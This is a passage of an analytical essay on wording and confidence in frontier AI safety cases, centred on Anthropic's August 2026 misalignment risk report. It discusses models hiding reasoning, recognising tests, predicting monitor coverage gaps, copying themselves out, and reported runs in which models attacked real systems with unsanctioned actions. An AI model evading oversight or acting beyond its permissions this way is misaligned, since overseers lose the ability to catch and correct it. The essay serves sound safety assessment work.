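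Anthropic's August 2026 risk report calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". A climate scientist could take that to mean a chance of at most 10%, and an intelligence analyst a chance of up to 20%. An author who uses a term like this has to say whose scale it comes from.

ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. A reader could easily take "low confidence" to mean that a research-related origin was improbable, even though the agency favoured it. AI safety writers can adopt this rule unchanged, since it only requires them to split one sentence into two.

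Neither scale works well for catastrophes, because neither distinguishes between the small probabilities that matter. A 1% chance of catastrophe is ten times the example threshold of 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use, but both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Aviation regulators use words for much smaller probabilities. In their guidance for airliners, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that happens about once in a billion flight hours or less often. An AI developer could define its own bands, for example "very low" for a chance below 0.1% over a stated period, "low" for 0.1% to 1%, and "moderate" for 1% to 10%.

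### Integrity levels as requirements

Engineers use safety integrity levels, from the international standard IEC 61508, to decide how dependable a protective system has to be. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would become dangerous once every ten years without protection, and the operator can accept this once every 5,000 years. The shutdown system has to make the event 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in 500 times it is needed. That puts it in level 2, which covers failure probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The engineers then have to use design and checking methods suited to that level. Higher levels call for more demanding methods, and for level 4, the highest, the standard highly recommends formal methods such as proof.

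An integrity level is therefore a requirement engineers set before they build anything. "Level 2" on a product does not mean that someone watched it work 499 times out of 500. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 similarly names a set of protections and does not measure how safe a model is.

People writing AI safety arguments can borrow engineers' practice of deciding in advance how strong the evidence must be. A developer might require a positive control and a second, independent search for any claim that could lead to a catastrophe if false, but accept a single benchmark for a claim about rude answers. They can't borrow the failure rates, however. Engineers can calculate how often a valve or sensor will fail from long records of similar parts, but for software they rely on methods that have worked before, and nobody has an equivalent list of methods for training a language model.

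### How readers interpret probability words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Later experiments found that printed definitions help only if readers see them when they read the term. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, speaking 17 languages, to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Most gave probabilities outside the official ranges, usually too close to 50%, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the IPCC intended. Putting the range beside the word brought their answers closer to the official ranges.

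Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people in 2019. An average of 32% of answers matched the official range when the terms had no definitions, and 66% did when the range appeared in brackets after the word. Giving readers a link to the table of definitions, or a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, did not substantially improve the match. A glossary at the back of a 186-page risk report is unlikely to do better.

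Readers may greatly overestimate a very small probability even when they see the number. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that occur in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients. Peter Knapp and colleagues told some heart patients that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect of a drug and gave others the actual frequency, 0.04%. Patients who saw the word put their own risk at 18% on average, while those who saw the number put it at 2.1%, which was still about 50 times too high.

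Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people read the same probability word as a higher chance when it described a more serious event. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about catastrophe than in one about a refused request, even if the writer means the same probability in both.

### How developers word their verdicts

Most developers avoid probability words by reporting whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the company's "critical capability levels" but had reached an "alert threshold" for cyberattacks, which is set lower as an early warning. Readers can get a sense of how close the model came from this, but not how likely harm is or how sure the company is that its tests would have shown the capability.

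OpenAI has sometimes reported its evidence separately from its decision. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having "High" biological capability and switched on the matching safeguards. It also said that it had no definitive evidence that the system met its definition of "High", so readers can see that OpenAI chose the label out of caution.

xAI used a number in its 2025 risk management framework, which required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This is a clear sampling claim that an outsider with the same queries could check. But it measures how often a safeguard fails on a test, and someone still has to judge what a 5% failure rate means for the chance of serious harm.

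Anthropic describes overall risk in words, often with a qualifier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's report on Claude Opus 4.6 called it "very low but not negligible". For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote "very low, but higher than" for previous models, so it kept the words "very low" even though it judged that the risk had grown.

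### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the word to "low" because the attacks on real systems had left it less certain of its arguments, although it thought the arguments probably still supported "very low". This change mainly reflected lower confidence, whereas the company had kept the same word when it thought the risk had risen.

Journalists understood the change in different ways. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presented it as an increase in risk. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also reported a higher risk level and attributed it to the incidents, without mentioning uncertainty. A story carried by Webull said greater uncertainty was part of the reason. The Next Web wrote that the change reflected uncertainty, "not new evidence".

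That last reading goes too far, because the incidents were new evidence about both the size of the risk and how far to trust Anthropic's estimate of it. They showed that the models would attack real targets in some circumstances, and that Anthropic's audits could miss such behaviour. A reader cannot tell from a single word how much each finding contributed. According to Claude's review of the report, which Anthropic published and The Next Web quotes, the decision was "genuinely contested", with senior people at the company on both sides.

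The scope and the models had changed as well. Anthropic's February report called the threat "sabotage", and the August report calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the August verdict covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased and slightly more capable system. The two ratings are therefore judgements about different models, and perhaps about slightly different dangers.

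Separate fields for likelihood and confidence would have made the change much easier to follow:

| Field | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sabotage; models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
| Basis | Judgement | Judgement |
| Likelihood, if the argument is sound | Very low | Probably still very low |
| Confidence in the argument | Not stated separately | Lower than in February |
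| Reason for the change | – | Attacks on real systems during tests |
| Published verdict | Very low | Low |

Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic did separate its conclusion from its confidence in that conclusion. It judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, the threshold it uses as an early warning. But it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to Axios, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. That showed readers which claim to examine. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

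### The case for a single word

A manager who has to approve a release, or an official who has to decide whether to intervene, needs to know what to do. One word is easy to remember and compare, and it stays intact when copied into a headline, where a table of fields may lose all its qualifications.

There is also a good argument for including doubt in the rating. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if a developer's safety argument is sound and 1% if it is flawed. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 0.06%. If an incident raises the chance of a flaw to 20%, the overall risk rises to about 0.21%. On the bands suggested above, the rating moves from "very low" to "low" only because the developer is less sure of the argument, and a decision-maker should be more cautious as a result. Anthropic's choice in August follows the same logic.

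The total would also be 0.21% if the chance of a flaw had stayed at 5% but the risk under a sound argument had risen to 0.17%. If the argument has become more doubtful, the developer should run better tests or get an outside review, which might bring the rating back down without any change to the model. If the model has become more dangerous, the developer should strengthen safeguards or restrict access. Readers who see only "low" cannot tell which response to expect.

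An undefined word also makes disagreement hard to resolve. thezvi thinks the August risk is at least "low" and perhaps "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined the difference. He and Anthropic might have the same probability in mind or quite different ones.

Some developers object that numbers would give a false impression of precision. In its discussion of automated research, Anthropic wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". That is a good reason not to print a single figure, but a range of the staff's estimates would show the disagreement. Vague labels can also lose information. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the kind of broad bands that probability words represent, the forecasts became less accurate. People could later check those forecasts against events, but nobody has a comparable record of predictions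 about AI catastrophes. For such risks, a number is useful mainly because others can see what the author meant and argue with it.

### Recommended wording

The best compromise is to keep a plain word for the decision and put a short explanation directly beside it. No single existing scale provides all the parts, but an author can take fixed ranges from ICD 203, separate confidence from likelihood as the IPCC does, and list reasons for lowering confidence as in GRADE. The explanation should cover four things:

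- **Basis:** one of the four, which the author should name even when the evidence seems obvious.
- **Likelihood:** a number or a defined word, with the range in brackets every time the word appears in a verdict. It needs an outcome and a period, and the author should say whether it allows for the chance that the argument is wrong.
- **Confidence:** high, moderate or low, in a separate sentence. If confidence is too low for a useful probability, the author should leave the probability out and say why.
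- **Reasons for lowering confidence:** each weakness in the evidence, with what would remove it.

With the invented figures above, a developer could write: "We judge the risk that this model contributes to a catastrophe in the next six months to be low (0.1% to 1%). If our safety argument is sound, the risk is about 0.01%. We have moderate confidence in that argument. We lowered our confidence from high because our audits missed attacks that were discovered later, and we will reconsider once an outside team has tested the audits on models with planted faults."

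If the developer's experts cannot agree, the second sentence might instead read, "Our eight reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 2%." That range spans three of the bands, so the developer would also have to explain why it chose "low".

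## Carrying labels up to the overall conclusion

A verdict such as "low (0.1% to 1%)" rests on many smaller claims, each with its own basis and doubts. Labelling each claim carefully doesn't show how strong a conclusion they support together. The conclusion can be shaky even if it rests on eight well-supported claims, and several weak pieces of evidence can sometimes combine to make it strong.

### Drawing the argument

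Most safety cases include a diagram of the argument. In Goal Structuring Notation, which dates from the 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram shows how the author has split that claim into smaller ones, and a circle points to a piece of evidence. Side boxes give the context, such as the model version. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the other common notation, has similar parts under different names. In both, the main claim is at the top and the evidence is at the bottom.

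*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an example whose top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these splits into further claims, down to those that rest directly on test results or expert opinion.

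A line in such a diagram means "supports", but it doesn't show how good the support is. In 2011 Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed marking the lines with small black squares, which they called assurance claim points. Each square refers to a separate confidence argument, which gives the reasons to trust that link and the gaps that remain. For a line from evidence to a claim, the argument covers why the evidence is trustworthy and relevant. For a line between claims, it covers why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. For a line to the context, it covers why the context is right, including, for example, how someone checked that the tested model is the one in use.

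Hawkins and colleagues kept these arguments out of the main diagram because safety cases that mixed the two were long, and readers lost track of the safety argument. A label can go at each square. The squares between claims are the easiest to neglect because no test result is attached to them.

### When every claim has to be true

Suppose a conclusion needs eight claims, and the author is 95% confident in each. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so the 5% doubts add up to 40%, and the author can be only 60% confident that all eight claims are true. If the claims are independent, the figure is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. It reaches 95% only if the claims are either all true or all false.

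| Confidence in each of eight claims | Guaranteed for all eight | If independent | If the doubts coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 43% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 92% | 99% |

To guarantee 95% for the whole set, the author would need about 99.4% confidence in each claim.

These figures describe confidence in the argument. A 34% chance that at least one claim is false does not mean a 34% chance of disaster, since the system may be safe for reasons the argument left out. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, we can be 95% confident in the forecast. That 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is, and it is separate from any probability stated in the forecast itself.

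### When two lines of evidence support one claim

A second line of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence. Suppose a search, like Kaur's, has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Starting from even odds, one clean search raises confidence that the model is acceptable to 90%, and a second, independent clean search raises it to 98.8%.

Most of that gain disappears if both searches share an assumption that may be false, such as that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a risky model would recognise both searches and behave as well as an acceptable one. Two clean searches then raise confidence to only 90%, and more searches of the same kind can't raise it above 91%. If the chance is 50%, confidence can't rise above 67%.

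These examples use the chance that a *risky* model would recognise the tests, which may be much higher than the rate a developer would measure in ordinary models.

A shared doubt has the opposite effect on a set of necessary claims. If eight claims all depend on one uncertain premise, they tend to be true or false together. This raises the chance that all eight hold, but it also means that if the premise is false, none of them can be relied on to limit the damage.

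### The eight claims in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains both structures. Its misalignment section uses eight numbered claims to argue for a verdict on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

In these claims, misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning future models' training data, or copying itself out of the company. A model's "covert capabilities" are its abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on.

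Anthropic divides the risk by its source and then adds up the parts:

- Risk through the eight pathways, from misalignment that nobody intended
  - Known misalignment: it would do little harm (Claim 2), and Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5)
  - Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment: it is very unlikely to exist (Claim 3), and Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6)
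  - Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment: it would do little expected harm (Claim 4), and Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5)
- Risk through other pathways: the list of pathways is sufficient (Claim 7)
- Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose: this is low (Claim 8)

Anthropic uses Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, to support claims in several branches rather than giving it a branch of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument is no longer a tree when a claim is established in one place and used in many. If a diagram repeats the claim under each branch, a single doubt about it can look like several small ones.

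For each kind of unintended misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. The eight claims therefore don't form a simple chain, and the 60% figure doesn't apply to them. For example, claims 3 and 6 back each other up, because Anthropic's defences may still work even if pervasive misalignment is a little more likely than the company thinks.

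The table below sorts the claims by basis. Anthropic does not classify them this way, and some could reasonably go elsewhere.

| Claim | Main support | Basis | Depends on Claim 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | Failed search | – |
| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | Review of observed misbehaviour; no sign of a hidden aim | Judgement, failed search | Yes |
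| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments, knowledge of the training, alignment assessment | Failed search, judgement | Yes |
| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Weaker versions of the same arguments; limits on what current models can do | Judgement, failed search | Yes |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophe from either known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring of internal use; tests of the monitors | Sampling, judgement | Yes |
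| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | The same defences, in a worse case | Judgement | Yes |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Staff's attempt to think of every pathway | Judgement | Partly |
| 8. Engineered misalignment is a low risk | It would be hard to do undetected, and few people have a motive | Judgement | Mostly not |

None of the eight claims relies on a proof. All but the first depend partly on judgement, so the overall conclusion is a judgement claim no matter how many tests support it.

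### How much depends on Claim 1

For each of Claims 2 to 4, Anthropic argues that it has looked for a kind of misalignment, has not seen it, and would probably have seen it if it were there. The last step depends on Claim 1. Sub-claim 3.1, for example, relies on experience with earlier models, which is much weaker evidence if those models could have hidden severe misalignment. Claims 5 and 6 depend on Claim 1 in another way, because Anthropic can hardly stop something it fails to notice. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

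As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance that unknown pervasive misalignment exists, a 10% chance that it would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 50% chance that Anthropic would fail to prevent this. Multiplying these gives 0.05%. If the models turn out to have strong covert capabilities, two protections that seemed separate could weaken together, raising the first figure to perhaps 10% and the last to 90%. The product would then be 0.9%, or 18 times as high.

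Sub-claim 5.1 is a more concrete example. Anthropic argues that a model would need to attempt something harmful many times, that monitors would cover many of these attempts, and that the company would probably catch at least one. According to thezvi, one of the monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential exchanges from the most common coding tools. If this monitor worked alone and caught half of the attempts it checked, each attempt would have a 12.5% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts would be 93%.

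That calculation assumes the attempts fall at random. But Anthropic says a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. If it made all 20 attempts in those gaps, this monitor would have no chance of catching it. Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and they did not name these gaps. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a failed search, and a model with covert capabilities might choose not to answer fully.

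The direct evidence for Claim 1 has the same weakness. Anthropic tested whether its models could reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave selectively, and the models did badly. thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and hide its ability. If so, the tests are least likely to detect these capabilities in the models that matter most. He takes some reassurance from examining the models' internal activity, which may be harder for a model to control.

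Anthropic lists four limitations of its own:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
- Models might recognise evaluations more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The first casts direct doubt on Claim 1, and the third weakens the tests behind it. The second matters most for the arguments from earlier models, and the fourth for Claim 4. Better results on the existing tests would do little to answer any of these doubts, because each is a reason those tests might miss something.

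The gap in Claim 2 was easier to close. When Anthropic published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of UK AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that the model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. But the finding is evidence about known misalignment, and anyone relying on the August verdict should recheck Claim 2 against it.

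Claim 1 may become harder to defend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing the reasoning out, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Base models that predict text better tend to be better at the first, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It also calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so two leading companies rely on much the same premise. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The label on Claim 1 should therefore say when the claim must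 be retested, such as after a new model or a change in training methods.

A protection that works against a covert model would remove the dependence, but more monitoring of the same kind would not. For instance, a strict limit on how fast data can leave a data centre slows a model that is copying itself out, whether or not anyone can read its reasoning.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework is a systematic way to look for such weaknesses. It involves assessing whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, and whether anyone has searched thoroughly for reasons it might be wrong.

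In a deductive step, the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This often requires an extra "side claim". For example, if a developer divides a risk into eight pathways and shows that each is small, the total is small only if the list is complete. Anthropic deserves credit for stating this side claim openly, as Claim 7. When authors can't yet support a side claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing "something missing here" in its place so that nobody forgets the gap.

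The support for Claim 7 is weak. Staff tried to think of every pathway and may have missed one. thezvi adds that Anthropic had already prepared for the eight pathways, so its readiness for them is poor evidence of its readiness for surprises. He also objects that the threat model focuses on intentional harm. He thinks the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm mostly as a side effect of pursuing something else.

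For evidence, Assurance 2.0 asks whether a result distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One measure, proposed by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. The measure runs from −1 to 1. If an acceptable model passes a search 90% of the time and a risky one 10%, a clean search scores 0.8. If the figures are 15% and 10%, it scores 0.2. If a risky model can hide well enough to pass as often as an acceptable one, it scores zero.

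Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that judges test results. Its developers validated it thoroughly, but on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation may be worthless for the changed ones. AI developers face this problem regularly. thezvi notes that when Anthropic reviews a model before internal use, the evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints.

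A defeater is a specific reason why an argument might be wrong. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim, such as the model having recognised that it was being tested. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a transcript in which a model successfully hid what it was doing. Authors tend to notice evidence that favours their own case, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying to write a case for the opposite conclusion. For example, Anthropic's staff could argue as persuasively as possible that Model 2 could sabotage safety research undetected.

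Under Assurance 2.0, an argument justifies belief once its authors have dealt with every doubt they could find and no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts may remain if the authors have examined and consciously accepted them. The doubt about Claim 1 is hard to accept under this standard, because Anthropic considers it credible enough to list and it could change the conclusion.

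### An attempt to calculate confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on the weight of evidence, though they find it useful to try out a range of figures. Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a part of the cyber argument with only seven components, all of which had to hold. They used two methods that match the arithmetic for necessary claims: adding up the doubts, and multiplying the probabilities as if the components were independent. With either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component.

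Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very difficult, especially for components that require predictions about the future. A whole safety case would be harder still. By the same arithmetic, a case with 50 necessary components would need 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and even 95% would be modest confidence for a claim about catastrophe.

They suggest two ways to address this. An author could support a claim with several different sub-arguments, which helps only to the extent that the sub-arguments don't share assumptions. Or the author could put the probability inside the claim, arguing that the chance of a given amount of damage is below some figure rather than that there is no unacceptable risk. It is easier to be confident in this weaker claim. Readers should watch for this trade-off, though, because "90% confident that the risk is below 1%" and "60% confident that the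 risk is below 0.1%" could describe the same evidence.

One way to get the probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's reasoning, and revise. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But an estimate can be repeatable and still wrong, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence, and thought the attempt was useful partly because it led to improvements in the safety case.

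Barrett and colleagues also propose ranking defeaters by how much each one would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. Doubt about Claim 1 would rank near the top of Anthropic's list on the first two criteria. They also want people outside the company to help look for defeaters. Outsiders need good access to do this, and the METR staff who reviewed the misalignment section did not have it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked from the report alone.

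### Whether the numbers can be trusted

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Some used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one claim depends on others, and some used alternatives to ordinary probability. The inventors had usually supported their method with a single example in which it gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples and found that every method could give implausible results. They concluded in 2017 that such methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

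Averaging confidence across claims is a plausible rule that can mislead. Suppose an author is 99% confident in seven necessary claims and 10% confident in the eighth. The average is 88%, whereas the product is 9%. The average hides the author's doubt about the eighth claim, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know.

This criticism does not affect the arithmetic of necessary claims, which follows from the rules of probability. If someone is 95% confident in each of eight claims and has no other information, they can't promise more than a 60% chance that all eight are true. It remains doubtful whether the 95% means anything, and whether the author has correctly identified which claims are necessary and how they depend on one another.

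One alternative is to count defeaters. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed recording how many defeaters an author has identified and resolved, so 8|10 means that eight of the ten identified have been resolved. This avoids invented probabilities, and the unresolved defeaters make a good list of work to do. As a score, however, it favors less thorough searches. An author who thought of two doubts and answered both gets 2|2, which looks better than 18|20 from a much more thorough search. The count also gives every doubt equal weight. A developer could report 10|11 after answering ten minor objections but not the objection that its models might be able to hide from every test.

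Practitioners tend to avoid calculating confidence. Simon Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people with experience of real safety cases, who most often gained confidence through peer review, by looking for defeaters, or with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and worried that numerical ones were subjective and hard to trust. The study is small and records preferences, so it doesn't show which methods lead to better decisions. But together with Graydon and Holloway's results, it is a good reason not to print a calculated confidence figure as the verdict. An author can still use numbers in a draft to find out which doubts matter, as with the 18-fold change above, and then focus on those.

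### The label on the conclusion

The general rule is that a conclusion may not carry a stronger label than its support allows. For a conclusion that needs all of its supporting claims, this means:

- The scope covers only what all the claims cover. If one claim is about Mythos 5 and another is about an older checkpoint, the author needs a further claim to connect them.
- If any necessary claim rests on judgement, so does the conclusion, and the label should name that claim.
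- Confidence is no higher than in the least certain claim, and usually lower.
- An assumption that several claims share appears in the conclusion's own label, with a list of the claims that depend on it.

thezvi finds what looks like a breach of this rule in the August report. Anthropic wrote that its claims probably still supported a verdict of "very low", but Claim 8 says only that the risk from engineered misalignment is "low". The total risk includes that part in full, and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Unless "low" means something different in Claim 8, the eight claims never supported "very low". The same objection would not work against Claim 2, although it also contains the word "low", because Anthropic multiplies that harm by the share it expects not to prevent.

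The rule is harder to apply to claims with several separate lines of support. Anthropic rates unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in Claim 3, but only "unlikely" in sub-claims 3.1 and 3.4 and "somewhat unlikely" in 3.2 and 3.3. A conclusion can legitimately be stronger than any of its supports, as this one is. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each line of evidence alone would lower someone's estimate from 50% to the corresponding figure. If the four lines were independent, together they would lower the estimate to about 1%.

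But all four lines partly assume that severe misalignment would have been visible. If there is a 10% chance that it would have escaped notice in all of them, the combined figure is about 10%. On the IPCC's scale both results are "very unlikely", although one is nearly nine times the other. thezvi suspects the problem is worse, because a dangerously misaligned model is the kind most likely to undermine an assessment that it recognises. An author who combines several lines of evidence to justify a stronger likelihood term should therefore state the assumptions they share and how likely those are to be false.

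Authors also have to decide which claims are necessary. A claim is necessary if deleting it breaks the argument, and the overall label should reflect any weakness in it, even if the claims around it are strong. A weak claim should not lower the label if the conclusion is equally well supported without it. Otherwise authors would have a reason to leave out honest but inconclusive evidence.

Under this rule, the August report could say something like this: "We judge the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Mythos 5 and Model 2 to be low. This judgement depends on our claim that the models are unlikely to be able to hide from our oversight. We tested that claim and found no strong ability to hide, but a model that recognised the tests could have passed them. If the claim is false, five of our seven other claims lose much of their support, and we would withdraw this judgement until we had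 reassessed them."

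## Checking a finished report for overclaims

An author can label a conclusion carefully in the body of a safety report and then leave most of the label out of the summary. The press office shortens the summary, and journalists shorten it again. A supported claim can unintentionally become an overclaim at any of these steps. A reviewer can catch this by tracing each important claim back from the headline, through the summary and the results section, to the test records.

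Reports inevitably leave out some detail. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) accepts this as long as readers can still reconstruct the main steps from result to claim. For each claim, Samadi asks what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, whether safeguards were on, what rule it used to turn the result into a verdict, and what uncertainty remained.

### How claims grow

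A report overclaims if it turns "we found none" into "there are none". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why the difference matters. Anthropic first counted three break-ins by its models, relying on an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could publish quickly. The search missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the count rose to four. Anthropic's later, much wider search "found no other cases of similar or worse severity". A summary of that result has to keep both "found" and the limit on severity.

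Combining several results into one verdict can widen the scope of a claim. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "Medium" for persuasion in its 2024 system card. Samadi points out that the voice mode had scored low and that the text mode only "marginally" crossed into medium risk. Overall, the model's texts were no more persuasive than those of professional writers, though they did better in three of 12 comparisons. Here the wider label overstated the risk, which is the safer mistake, but a reader who saw only "Medium" would not know that it came from one mode and a narrow margin.

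A claim's stated scope can also omit the safeguards that were on during testing. Samadi warns that if a developer emphasises results with safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes partly from the filters around it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoids this by reporting how often attacks succeeded with and without safeguards.

Headlines often omit the baseline rate. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it announced that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That could mean a fall from 50% to 9% or from 0.5% to 0.09%, which would matter very differently to users.

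The full documents are often not much better. Kaur checked nine public disclosures about advanced models and found only one measured outcome with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the nine reported how strongly the results were correlated, which readers need to know to interpret the count. The Claude 2 card was among the nine, so its four flagged prompts out of 328 must be the one complete count, though even that does not give the share of harmful responses. Kaur calls the check preliminary, and nine documents are too few for an industry-wide figure. But developers could print the missing numbers with almost no effort.

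An author can also overclaim by measuring something convenient and reporting it as something more important. Google DeepMind studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Counting how many attacks from a fixed list succeed is easy, but real attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. Google DeepMind also tested adaptive attacks and, as Samadi reports, warned that tests without them can create false confidence. A clean result on the fixed list supports the claim that the agent resisted those attacks, but the claim that it is robust to prompt injection also needs evidence from adaptive attacks.

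Finally, a result for one model can be mistaken for a result about another. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but many readers took the score to describe the downloadable model, which later ranked 32nd. This claim was about quality, but the same mistake can happen with a safety result.

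An author who applies an earlier result to a new model should say where that result stops applying, as Anthropic did in the assessment discussed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR sets similar limits on its own reviews.

Interpretability papers have an additional problem, since their verbs often imply stronger causal evidence than the method supplied.

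### How a survey became "very low"

In May 2026 METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and concluded that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. The model had scored too highly on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

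The crucial question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains enough detail to follow the answers from the survey to the conclusion:

| Stage | What it contained | What changed |
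|---|---|---|
| Survey | Eleven people chose "under 50%" and five gave other answers | – |
| Follow-up | Anthropic questioned the five. Four then came down to "under 50%", and one never answered directly | Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied higher risk |
| Risk report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" | A missing answer became a "no", and the 50% disappeared |
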